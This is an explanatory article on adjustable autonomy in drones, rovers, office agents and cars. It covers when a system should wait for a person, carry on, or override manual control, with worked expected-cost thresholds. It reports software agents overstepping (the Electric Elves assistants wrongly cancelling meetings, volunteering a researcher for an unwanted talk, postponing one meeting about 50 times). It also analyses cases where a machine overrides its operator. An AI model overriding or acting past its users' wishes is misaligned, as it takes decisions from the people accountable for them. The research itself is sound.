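# When an autonomous system should wait, continue or take control: adjustable autonomy and the override of manual control

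## The three choices an autonomous system has when something is wrong

Adjustable autonomy is a design that lets the share of decisions a machine makes on its own change while it is running. NASA worked on it for Mars rovers and Honeywell for oil refineries, and it is now also used in cars, aircraft and software agents. It matters most when something goes wrong, because the design then determines who decides what happens next.

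Suppose a pilot sends a small drone along a line of pylons to photograph them, and watches from a few kilometres away. Halfway along, the drone's two satellite receivers start to give positions thirty metres apart. At least one is wrong, and the drone has no third receiver to help identify which. The drone can hover, alert the pilot and wait for an instruction. It can carry on photographing pylons, in case the discrepancy is harmless or passes. Or it can disregard the pilot's command and fly home. Waiting for an instruction reduces the drone's autonomy, since a decision it was making passes to the pilot. Carrying on leaves its autonomy unchanged. Flying home increases its autonomy, because the drone takes over the pilot's decision about when to end the flight.

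Any of these choices can go badly. Hovering drains the battery, and the pilot may not answer. A drone that continues with the faulty receiver may hit a pylon. Flying home requires a reliable position, which the drone no longer has.

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual page for an open-source drone autopilot, covers diverging satellite positions, lost radio links, low batteries and many other problems. For most of these, the default is to wait before acting. The drone holds its position for a set number of seconds (a fixed-wing model circles) so that the pilot can notice and step in. If the pilot does nothing, the drone carries out whatever action its owner chose beforehand. The mildest settings are to ignore the problem or send a warning, which amounts to continuing. The more severe ones are to return, land, stop the motors or shut off all the controllers. Moving the control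 sticks is the most natural way for a pilot to step in, but it has no effect during the hold. The pilot must switch flight modes to regain control.

The right choice also depends on whether a pilot is flying. When a multicopter loses its position estimate under manual control, PX4 leaves more to the pilot by switching to a simpler mode that holds only height or, if it can't do that, only keeps the aircraft stable. If the radio link is also lost, or the drone was flying itself, PX4 takes more control and tries to return home. It lands if it has no valid global position, and only descends if it has no position estimate at all.

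### Where the idea came from

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, is the usual starting point. It is now best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does the whole job. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and gives the person time to stop it, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. PX4's hold followed by a return home is close to level 6.

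A designer could choose one level from that scale and fix it permanently. In the late 1990s, researchers began to treat the level as something to change during operation. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, defined adjustable autonomy in those terms and allowed a human user, another system or the autonomous system itself to change the level. A system's level can refer to how complex its commands are, how many of its subsystems run by themselves, how long it runs alone, and under what circumstances it will override manual control. Taking control away from a person was therefore part of the concept early on. When an astronaut drives their rover, the software should keep the driver from accidentally draining the batteries or tipping the vehicle over. The rover also calls a human for help when needed, because this makes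 it simpler to design than a rover that must handle every situation alone.

In March 1999, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on adjustable autonomy at Stanford. There, in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, Musliner and Krebsbach (1999) described a system Honeywell was building to help refinery operators handle abnormal situations.

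Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) wrote in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that whether and when to transfer control was "arguably the fundamental research problem" of the field. They also collected the rules that earlier systems had used. One system handed a decision to the user when its uncertainty was high, others when a mistake could do significant harm or when the software lacked the ability to decide, and another when the expected benefit of asking exceeded that of acting. These rules all cover giving a decision to a person, not taking one away, which is harder to justify.

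The literature has since grown large, and its terms are used loosely. Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019), in *Adjustable autonomy*, reviewed 171 papers. Related work is called "shared control", in which person and machine act on a task together, or "traded control", in which they take turns. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, surveyed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 12 that used traded control and 32 that blended the two parties' inputs. Recent robotics research is thus more often about blending commands than about handing over a decision and waiting, though the handover is usually what matters in an emergency.

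### Two directions of override

In a human override, a person's command replaces what the machine is doing, as when the drone pilot switches modes during the hold. In a machine override, the machine's action replaces, blocks or counters a person's manual control. Ordinary drones can already do this. PX4's *Failsafe Simulation*, a web page that runs the same code as the aircraft, treats the mode the pilot has commanded as an "intended mode", which the failsafe logic can override.

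An override can be a person taking control from the machine or the machine taking control from a person. The first requires that the person notices the problem and has a control that works, while the second requires that the machine has correctly judged the person to be mistaken, absent or too slow. A design may allow only one of these, but if it allows both, it needs a rule for when they conflict. In version 2.0 of PX4, a pilot whose drone crosses an inner boundary and goes into a hold can take over again by changing mode. If the drone then crosses the outer boundary, PX4 applies the more severe of the two boundary actions, even though the pilot has taken over.

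Where the two parties' commands mix, a formula makes the directions visible. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common form:

u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

Here u_human and u_AI are the commands from each side, for instance velocities or forces, and α is a number from 0 to 1. A human override sets α to 0, which gives the person full control, and a complete machine override sets it to 1, which gives the machine full control. A machine that only resists the person's steering keeps α between those values. Some systems vary α as they run, according to how close an obstacle is or how confidently they can infer what the person intends.

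The formula does not specify who may set α, which depends on the distinction between control, authority and responsibility. The person or system acting has control, the one who may decide, including who acts, has authority, and the one who answers for the result has responsibility. When a learner drives with an instructor, the learner has control, but the instructor has the authority to take over and much of the responsibility if he fails to.

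The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight that would separate authority over the flight from control of the aircraft. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), "flight coordinators" would have authority over the flight and issue high-level commands through automated systems, but software would steer. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out direct control by a pilot. Under the proposed rule, a coordinator whose drone's receivers disagreed could order it to hold or return but could not fly it by hand, so a human could override the software only through the commands it offers. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent its final version for White House review on 10 July 2026.

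Responsibility tends to stay with the person even when authority or control has moved to the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, note that an operator who misread a situation may face legal accusation after an accident. They doubt that blaming him is wise when he had almost no time to act, even if he formally held every authority. It seems right that nobody should answer for more than they had the authority to decide, or hold authority over something they are unable to do. A machine override strains this principle in a different way, by taking authority from the person. Inagaki and Sheridan accept that the human is not in command while the override lasts, so machine-initiated transfers break with the doctrine that a person should always be in command. Farhadi and colleagues still defend a version of that doctrine, with the human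 as team leader, partly because it keeps clear who is accountable.

### Where the anomaly lies

An anomaly is a situation that the designers did not provide for or that the system does not expect. It can be in the world, the machine or the person, and the sensible choice depends a good deal on which of these it is in.

The first kind of problem lies in the world around the system. For example, a rover may reach ground unlike anything its planners had in mind. The vehicle works and the crew are alert, but the rover lacks knowledge that a person may have. This favors reducing autonomy and consulting a person. Scerri and colleagues met the same situation in an office, where a software assistant could only estimate whether its user would reach a meeting on time, but the user knew. However, they found that constant questions were disruptive. Asking can also be slow on Mars, where, as Dorais and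 colleagues point out, a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and return.

A fault in the system itself is different because it may impair the system's ability to choose the right response. If the system can isolate the fault, it has good reason to keep its autonomy and continue with the parts that still work. Dorais and colleagues describe an imagined day at a Mars base in which the power controller detects a faulty circuit, reroutes electricity around it and leaves the repair for the crew to do the next day. If the system cannot isolate the fault, it should hand over control or stop. It should not take more control from a person based on sensors that may be faulty.

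The case for increasing autonomy is strong only when the anomaly lies in the person, because asking that person what to do is then of little use. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish a person who fails to do something necessary, such as a distracted driver who does not brake when the car ahead slows sharply, from a person who does something wrong, such as a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. A person can also lose contact with the system. When a drone loses its pilot's radio signal, it keeps flying on the last stick position it received until a timer runs out, so the PX4 project advises owners to keep that timer short.

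One observation can fit several of these explanations. Two receivers may disagree because steel pylons reflect the satellite signals or because one receiver is failing. A pilot who veers off the route may have made a mistake, or may have seen a helicopter that the drone's sensors missed. The choices recommended so far depend on the machine locating the anomaly correctly, which it will sometimes fail to do.

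A detector can raise a false alarm, which reports a danger that is absent, or it can miss a danger that is present. Misses can be silent. For example, PX4 has an optional feature that sends a drone home while the battery still has enough charge for the trip. If the autopilot measures the battery itself, the feature never triggers and gives no warning unless someone has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how often the danger is present when the detector checks for it. When a danger is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector may be false.

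### Why a safe stop fits none of the three

Many systems can also make a safe stop, in which the machine brings itself to a state that should carry little risk, as when a car halts at the roadside or a drone lands. This reduces the machine's autonomy in one sense and increases it in another, though it looks cautious and people tend to class it with pausing and asking. When the drone over the pylons lands, it gives up its task and so no longer gets anything done by itself. But it also starts the descent and flies it alone, possibly while the pilot is telling it to carry on, so it has taken full control of the decision.

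Both descriptions are correct, because what happens to the task and who makes the decision are separate matters. The three choices distinguish only who decides. A safe stop is better understood as a fallback that any of them can end in. A drone may land because its pilot never answered, because it continued until it no longer could, or because it overrode the pilot. PX4's opening hold shows the same distinction on a small scale, because a drone moving under manual control must take over the flying in order to wait.

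Some systems also cannot stop in place. A fixed-wing drone, for example, cannot hover. If it loses its position estimate, has no pilot to take over, and cannot return or land under guidance, the PX4 autopilot makes it circle at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the estimate recovers. If the estimate does not recover, the drone descends onto whatever is below. Regulators call the end state of a safe stop a "minimal risk condition", and the remaining risk depends on where the machine is when the stop begins.

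## Comparing the expected cost of waiting, continuing and taking control

A machine that detects something wrong rarely knows how serious it is. Decision theory offers a way to choose regardless. The designer lists the states the world might be in, for instance "the danger is real" and "the alarm is false", and assigns each choice a cost in each state. The machine multiplies each cost by the probability of its state, adds up the results for each choice, and takes the choice with the lowest total:

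expected cost of a choice = Σ (probability of a state × cost of the choice in that state)

The expected cost is an average over many similar occasions. A drone that follows the rule will sometimes fly home unnecessarily and sometimes continue into danger, but over many flights no other policy using the same information has a lower average cost, provided the probabilities and costs are right. The unit of cost is arbitrary, since doubling every cost leaves the ranking unchanged.

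### Thresholds for acting and asking

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this rule to office software. His system, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft's email program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with an appointment filled in.

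Suppose first that it can only act or do nothing, and let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Horvitz works with utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The expected utility of acting is

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

and doing nothing has a matching expression. Plotted against p, each is a straight line, and the lines cross at a threshold p*. Setting them equal gives

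p* = L / (L + G)

where L is what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing, and G is what a wanted action gains. If an unwanted calendar window does a quarter as much harm as a wanted one does good, p* is 0.2, and LookOut should act whenever its estimate is above one in five.

The threshold depends on the user's circumstances. If the user is absorbed in another task, an unwanted window is more disruptive, so L and the threshold both rise. On a large screen, the window covers less of the user's work, so the threshold falls. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse.

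Asking adds a third line to the graph. An unneeded question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but a user who wants the service would rather get it than be asked about it. The line for asking is therefore higher than the line for acting at the end where the user doesn't want the service, and lower at the end where the user does. This replaces the single threshold with two. LookOut does nothing below the first, asks between them, and acts above the second.

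A system can also choose an intermediate option, such as doing only part of a task. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that software do less, but do it correctly, under uncertainty.

### A drone with a battery warning

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close the window. The same calculation applies when mistakes are serious. For example, the drone photographing pylons might get matching readings from its receivers but a warning of a failing cell from its battery monitor. If the warning is correct, the drone will lose power and fall. The pilot has told it to finish the line. It can continue, hover and ask the pilot, or take control and fly home.

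Let q be the probability that the danger is real. We take q as given, because estimating it from a detector's output is a separate problem. The costs are invented, with the loss of the drone set at 100.

| Choice | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the danger is real | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 100q |
| Ask the pilot | 5 | 30 | 5 + 25q |
| Take control and fly home | 20 | 2 | 20 − 18q |

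Asking the pilot about a false alarm wastes a little time. Asking is worse when the danger is real, because hovering uses power and the pilot may answer late or wrongly. An unnecessary flight home means repeating the job.

Continuing has a lower expected cost than asking when 100q is less than 5 + 25q, which means q is below 5/75, or about 0.07. Asking has a lower expected cost than taking control when 5 + 25q is less than 20 − 18q, which means q is below 15/43, or about 0.35. So the drone should continue when q is below 0.07, ask when q is between 0.07 and 0.35, and take control when q is above 0.35.

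As the danger rises, the drone's autonomy stays the same at first, falls when the drone consults the pilot, and then rises above its starting point. A small change in q around 0.35 switches the drone from deferring to the pilot to overriding him. The switch barely changes the expected cost, which is about 14 for both choices there, but the pilot may find it baffling.

Some of the older rules that Scerri and colleagues collected give worse results on these figures. If the system consulted a person whenever uncertainty was high, it would ask at q = 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, even though asking costs 17.5 there and flying home costs 11. If it consulted a person whenever a mistake could do serious harm, it would ask at every alarm, even at q = 0.01, where asking costs 5.25 and continuing costs 1. The decision has to take uncertainty, possible harm and the cost of asking into account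 together.

### When there is no time to ask

Now suppose that the cell would fail quickly, leaving little more power than the flight home needs. Flying home at once still costs 2 if the danger is real, but hovering for an answer uses up the spare power. Asking when the danger is real then costs, say, 90 instead of 30, so the expected cost of asking is 5 + 85q.

Asking now is better than continuing only when q is above 0.33, and better than flying home only when q is below 0.15. No value of q meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. The drone should continue when q is below about 0.17, the point where 100q equals 20 − 18q, and take control when q is above it.

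Time pressure can make the drone either continue or override the pilot when it would otherwise have asked. It now continues at a q of 0.1 and overrides the pilot at 0.25. The range of q in which asking is best narrows gradually as the cost of asking in real danger rises from 30, and disappears at about 75. A single figure for asking also leaves out how long the drone should wait for an answer before giving up.

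Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a similar result for aircraft. When an engine fails during the takeoff roll, the pilot should abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it has reached V1. The pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, analyse it, decide and begin to slow down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki used a probabilistic model of the expected loss after an alert and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

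Another option that followed from the model was to change the display and leave the pilot in charge throughout. An "Engine failure" message calls for aborting the takeoff before V1 and continuing after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message. A display that read "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. However, in experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as passing authority between pilot and computer did.

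### Comparing the person's errors with the machine's

In the drone example, the cost of asking includes the pilot's mistakes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, account for such mistakes explicitly in a criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system is the better choice for detecting failures. To apply it, the designer needs the probabilities that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the base rate of failures, and the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones.

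If right decisions cost nothing, the comparison reduces to calculating one quantity for the person and one for the automation, and choosing the lower:

b · m · C_miss + (1 − b) · f · C_false

Here b is the base rate, m and f are the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, and the two Cs are the costs of those errors. Suppose an automatic system misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, while a person misses 20% and raises a false alarm in 1%. Let a miss cost 100 and a false alarm 20. The person is then the better choice if failures make up less than about 4% of cases, and the automation is better above that. When failures are rare, most of the automation's expected cost comes from false alarms, which the person raises less often.

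These calculations require an error rate for the person, which designers often don't have. If the person misses 5% of failures instead of 20%, the crossover base rate moves from 4% to about 17%. Between those two base rates, the choice of who should do the job depends on the person's error rate, which may be little more than a guess.

The drone's thresholds also depend on an uncertain estimate of the pilot's error rate. Suppose that the cost of 30 for asking in real danger consists of 10 for the delay plus a 20% chance that the pilot wrongly says to carry on, which costs 100. If the pilot's error rate is actually 5%, asking is best when the probability of danger is between about 0.06 and 0.54. If it is 50%, asking is best only between about 0.11 and 0.21. The error rate changes the upper threshold, above which the drone overrides the pilot, much more than the lower one. A designer who is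 too pessimistic about pilots will therefore build a drone that overrides them too readily.

A designer who can assign a probability to each possible error rate needs only the average of those rates, because the expected cost rises linearly with the error rate. But that average may describe few actual situations. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, points out that people's competence changes as they learn, and that the time they need to switch from other work depends on what they were doing and how tired they are. The average will understate the error rate of a tired pilot who has just looked up from another screen.

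### Learning the right level from approvals and overrides

An alternative to guessing how a person will respond is for the machine to learn it in use. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, designed a planner that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy at which to carry it out. Their main version has four levels:

- With no autonomy, a person performs the action.
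- With verified autonomy, the machine asks for approval before it acts.
- With supervised autonomy, the machine acts while a person watches, ready to override it.
- With unsupervised autonomy, the machine acts without anyone's involvement.

The machine records each approval, refusal, override and absence of response, and from these it estimates how likely each one is in a given situation. The estimates feed into its plans. Under supervision, for example, the probability that an action leads to a state s is

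P(no override) · P(machine's action leads to s) + P(override) · P(person's action leads to s)

The planner compares the expected cost of reaching the goal at each level of autonomy, including the cost of the person's time. Basich and colleagues define the system's "competence" in a situation as the level that would have the lowest expected cost if the machine knew exactly how likely each human response was. Competence therefore depends on both the machine and the person. A capable robot with a distrustful supervisor has low competence, because frequent overrides raise the expected cost of the higher levels.

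The machine has to try a level of autonomy to learn about it, which could be dangerous. The design therefore uses "gated exploration", in which the machine needs a person's permission to try a previously forbidden level. Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually settles on the level with the lowest expected cost in every situation. The proof assumes that the person responds fairly consistently, that the pattern of responses doesn't change, that every situation keeps recurring, and that the person will permit each step on the way to the best level.

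In a simulated test of the method, a delivery robot had to cross a campus with crosswalks and with doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. In the first run of a fixed delivery, the robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 150th run it had stopped asking for approval, and it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. It had received about 275 responses from the person by then, and was using the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost in almost every situation it could still reach. With random deliveries, it needed about 450 runs and 375 responses to do the same across the whole campus.

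In another simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It initially needed permission to pull out, but once in the oncoming lane it could not ask, because stopping there to wait for an answer was unsafe. This is the same as the short-time drone case, except that the designers manually removed the option of asking. With fewer than 60 responses, the car reached the lowest-cost level in almost 90% of situations.

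In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated car with supervisors of varying reliability. The car navigated a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, and its supervisors gave the standard response at least 80%, at least 90% or 100% of the time. With all of them, the car found the lowest-cost level of autonomy in every situation it could reach, but the least consistent supervisor had to give roughly twice as many responses. A supervisor who began at 60% and improved with each trip did about as well as the more reliable ones. The car also learned to avoid the downtown and the university, where it would have needed more help.

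Real drivers were harder to predict. Basich and colleagues measured how strongly two safety drivers' overrides of a prototype car correlated with the features of the situation included in the car's model. The strongest correlation was about 0.4 for one driver and 0.55 for the other. One feature was associated with slightly fewer overrides of a certain type by the first driver and with more by the second. The model evidently left out much of what led the drivers to intervene.

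A driver may take over because cars are queuing behind, even though waiting is safe. If the car's model leaves out the queue, the driver's overrides look random. In simulations where the model had such gaps, the car learned to hand control to the person in many situations it could have managed alone. Basich and colleagues therefore added a procedure that searches for unused features that would better predict the person's responses. With it, the car found the right level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it met when passing an obstacle, using fewer than 50 responses.

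Learning from the supervisor's responses reduces the car's unnecessary requests for help, but those responses may be poor. The car learns what its supervisor will tolerate. If the supervisor approves a dangerous manoeuvre, the approval counts in favour of that manoeuvre, and the method relies on the supervisor to stop anything the car can't do safely. Basich and colleagues also assume that the human is always the authority. Their system can learn when to ask and when to continue, but it has no level of autonomy at which it would override a person.

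### Who sets the costs

A machine that learns how a person responds still has to be given the costs of those responses. In the Amherst simulation, Basich and colleagues set a cost of 10 for having a person drive, 2 for an approval request and 1 for supervision, with 3 more for a refusal and 10 more for an override. The car settled on the levels of autonomy with the lowest cost under those figures. If a supervisor finds constant watching more tiring than occasional driving, the figures are wrong for him, and the car will learn the wrong levels.

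Experts who agree on the facts can still get different answers if they count different costs. Inagaki describes how he and two colleagues compared levels of automation in a simulation of a leaking steam generator at a nuclear power plant. The emergency procedure took the least time, on average, when the computer gave the operator a limited period to veto each action. The operator's mental workload was lowest when the computer acted first and informed him afterwards. A designer still has to decide how much extra workload a faster response is worth.

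LookOut gave this decision to the user, who could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. That is reasonable when the user bears most of the consequences. Goodrich and Boer (2000) likewise argue in *Designing Human-Centered Automation* that a decision to replace an operator must consider the operator's preferences and capabilities, as well as what the technology can do. But a drone crash may hurt someone under the power line who has no say in the settings, so an operator who counts only the price of the drone will set the cost of continuing too low.

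A threshold for taking control implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if nobody wrote that down. If a machine takes control whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%, and its only alternative is to continue, the formula for p* implies that failing to act on a real danger is 19 times as bad as acting on a false one. A regulator or user can ask whether that ratio is acceptable without knowing how the software works.

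### Harm that cannot be undone

Designers may hesitate to trade some severe losses against wasted time, and one response is to give those losses a very high cost. If losing the drone costs 1,000 instead of 100, and the pilot still errs 20% of the time, asking in real danger costs 210. The drone should then ask once the probability of danger reaches about 0.006, and take control at about 0.07 instead of 0.35. Greater caution about crashes therefore makes the drone override its pilot at a much lower probability of danger, as long as flying home remains safe. If flying home could also cause a crash, its cost would have to rise too, and the threshold for taking control would fall less or could even rise.

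Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A well-known alternative is minimax, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. In the original drone example, the worst cases are 100 for continuing, 30 for asking and 20 for flying home. Under minimax, the drone therefore flies home at every alarm, however unlikely the danger. Ignoring probabilities makes sense when nobody can estimate them, but with an oversensitive battery monitor, false alarms would keep the drone from ever finishing a line.

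Zilberstein proposes ranking the aims instead. He calls a state a "dead end" if the system can no longer reach its goal even with human help, as when a Mars rover has drained its battery and can't recharge it. Any other state is "live". The planner should first try to stay in live states, and only then minimise the cost of reaching the goal. He adds that a system might have to override human actions that lead to dead ends, or wait to give people more time to step in.

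Applied strictly, this ranking has the same problem as minimax, because a tiny reduction in the chance of a crash would outweigh any amount of wasted work. A designer can avoid this by having the planner treat choices as equally safe when their chances of a dead end differ by less than a set tolerance. To set the tolerance, the designer again has to judge how much risk the work is worth.

Designers can also forbid certain choices. Users of the office assistants that Scerri and colleagues built wanted a guarantee that they would make particular decisions themselves, so the researchers let them set constraints that the software could not override. Basich and colleagues recommend starting with tight restrictions where failure could do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where testing has shown little risk. Such limits protect against errors in the costs and probabilities,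 but they can also rule out the best choice. Suppose the pilot has forbidden the drone to fly home without approval, and the cell is failing fast, with a q of 0.9. Flying home would have an expected cost of 3.8, while asking, the best choice still allowed, has an expected cost of 81.5.

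## Waiting for a person who may not answer

A machine that asks a person for a decision also needs a rule for how long to wait. Scerri and colleagues learned how much this matters from the Electric Elves, office assistants they built for their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. It reached the user through a dialog box on a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone. Its most frequent and most difficult task was to decide whether the user would get to a meeting on time.

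The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. It built one decision tree (a set of nested tests derived from examples) to predict what the user would want, and another to predict whether the user would want Friday to do it without asking. When the second tree predicted that the user would want to be asked, Friday asked and waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time waiting in the meeting room because no answer came.

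The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted by itself after five minutes without an answer. This helped, but Scerri and colleagues describe some dramatic failures once the system ran day and night. When the time ran out, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. Tambe's Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't take into account the nuisance to everyone else.

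Having Friday wait without limit did not account for the problems the delay caused the user's colleagues. The time limit let Friday decide after five minutes of silence, even though it had asked because it was bad at the decision and waiting had not made it any better.

### Planning beyond the first question

The solution was for the agent to plan, before asking, what it would do if the person didn't answer. A "transfer-of-control strategy" is a sequence of steps that the agent follows until it or a person makes the decision. Some steps pass the decision to a person or back to the agent, usually with a time limit. Others allow more time for the decision by changing what the rest of the team expects, for instance by postponing the meeting.

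Scerri and colleagues write H for the human, A for the agent and D for a step that allows more time. When the first version of Friday asked, it followed H, which left the decision with the human. The second followed H(5)A, which gives the human five minutes to answer before the agent acts. In a longer strategy, HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, gives the human more time and then decides itself.

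This example uses invented figures to show how much a fallback helps. Suppose a wrong or missing decision carries a penalty of 100, and asking the human carries a penalty of 1. The machine is wrong 10% of the time and the human 2%. The human has an 80% chance of answering in time.

- Acting alone costs 0.1 × 100 = 10.
- Asking and waiting without a fallback costs 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22.6.
- Asking and then acting if no answer comes costs 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.6.

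Adding the fallback therefore changes asking from the worst choice to the best. But if the human has only a 10% chance of answering in time, asking first and acting if no answer comes has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2, which is slightly worse than acting alone. In general, if r is the probability of an answer in time, the expected loss is 11 − 8r, so asking is better than acting alone only when r is above 0.125. Without the fallback, r must be above about 0.93.

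The example assumes that the machine can decide as well after waiting as before. Often it can't, for instance when a drone has used up its spare battery while waiting. With r at 0.8, asking first still has a lower expected loss than acting at once, as long as the loss from the late fallback is below 37. A designer can therefore accept a rather poor fallback if people usually answer.

### When to take the decision back

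The example has one deadline and one probability of an answer. The full model lets the relevant quantities change from minute to minute. It has four parts:

- **Decision quality, EQ(t),** is the expected value of the decision that a particular person or agent would make at time t. It reflects both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.
- **Response probability, P(t),** describes how likely an answer is to arrive at each moment.
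- **Wait cost, W(t),** is the harm from having no decision until time t. It can only grow, up to a deadline after which further delay does no more harm.
- **The cost of buying time** is the price of a step such as postponing the meeting. In return, the wait cost afterwards grows as if it were earlier.

A decision made at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost. The expected utility of a strategy is the average of this value over all the times at which the decision might come:

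EU = ∫ P(t) · [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P and EQ belong to whoever holds the decision at time t. For a strategy of asking and then acting at time T, the formula splits in two:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [EQ_human(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) · [EQ_agent(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent's fallback. If the agent acts to gain more time, the penalty for doing so is subtracted from the total, and the later values of W change.

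The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of more waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement:

(expected wait cost by the time of an answer) − W(t) > EQ_human(t) − EQ_agent(t)

An agent deciding at time t whether to keep waiting should ignore the harm already done, because acting now can't undo it. So if the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting until the person answers, however long that takes.

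Suppose that the agent loses 1 point for each minute it waits, that the human's decision is worth 10 points more than the agent's, and that the expected wait for an answer is five minutes, however long the agent has already waited. When the agent asks, it can expect to lose 5 points by waiting and gain 10 from the answer. After an hour of silence it has lost 60 points, but it can still expect to lose only 5 more and gain 10 if it keeps waiting, and the same is true after a day.

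The weak point is the assumption that the chance of an answer stays constant, since silence is usually evidence that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance at the start that the user has gone home, and that a user at her desk answers within 15 minutes about 95% of the time. After 15 minutes of silence, the chance that she has gone home is about 69%. The expected wait grows as the silence continues, and at some point the agent should act. The same is true when each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the last, as when a roomful of people grows steadily more impatient.

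Scerri and colleagues also worked out when it is worth delaying a decision to give the user more time to answer. In their example, postponing a meeting helped most when the chance of a prompt answer was moderate. The extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer anyway or can't be reached.

### The Electric Elves in use

The researchers used a Markov decision process to choose a strategy for each meeting. This extends the expected-cost calculation to a series of decisions. For each possible state, an algorithm finds the action with the best expected total, including what is likely to follow. Friday's version had 2,800 states per meeting, described by details such as the user's location, the time left and any answer so far. Friday could ask, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. The researchers could set a higher penalty for each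 successive postponement, and they effectively prohibited a fourth, which ruled out a repeat of the 50 delays.

The best strategy depended heavily on where the user was. Replies took about five minutes on average at a workstation and an hour by handheld computer. For a small meeting with the user in her office, the model scored acting alone at 14.8, asking without a fallback at −277, and asking and then acting at 41.9. For a large meeting in which an absent user had only a passive role, acting alone and asking first both scored 14.6.

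Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier serious mistakes recurred. The remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the users belonged to the group that built the system and the study had no parallel group using the old version. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

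As the researchers raised the planner's penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of states in which Friday would ask first rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm and Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, the risk of a slow answer was too great, so Friday decided alone despite its poor judgement.

Another experiment used randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with wait costs that rose exponentially at different rates. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When wait costs rose very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there, but when they rose fast, to ask, wait briefly and then take control back.

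A simple rule can still work where conditions hardly vary. The group chose speakers for its research meetings by auction, and the stakes and pattern of bids were much the same each time. The researchers replaced the planner for this task with three lines of code that asked a person and then acted. In tests on records of past auctions, which ran for days, the code and the planner closed the bidding within a few hours of each other.

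### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, an Alphabet company, spent some time in the affected area.

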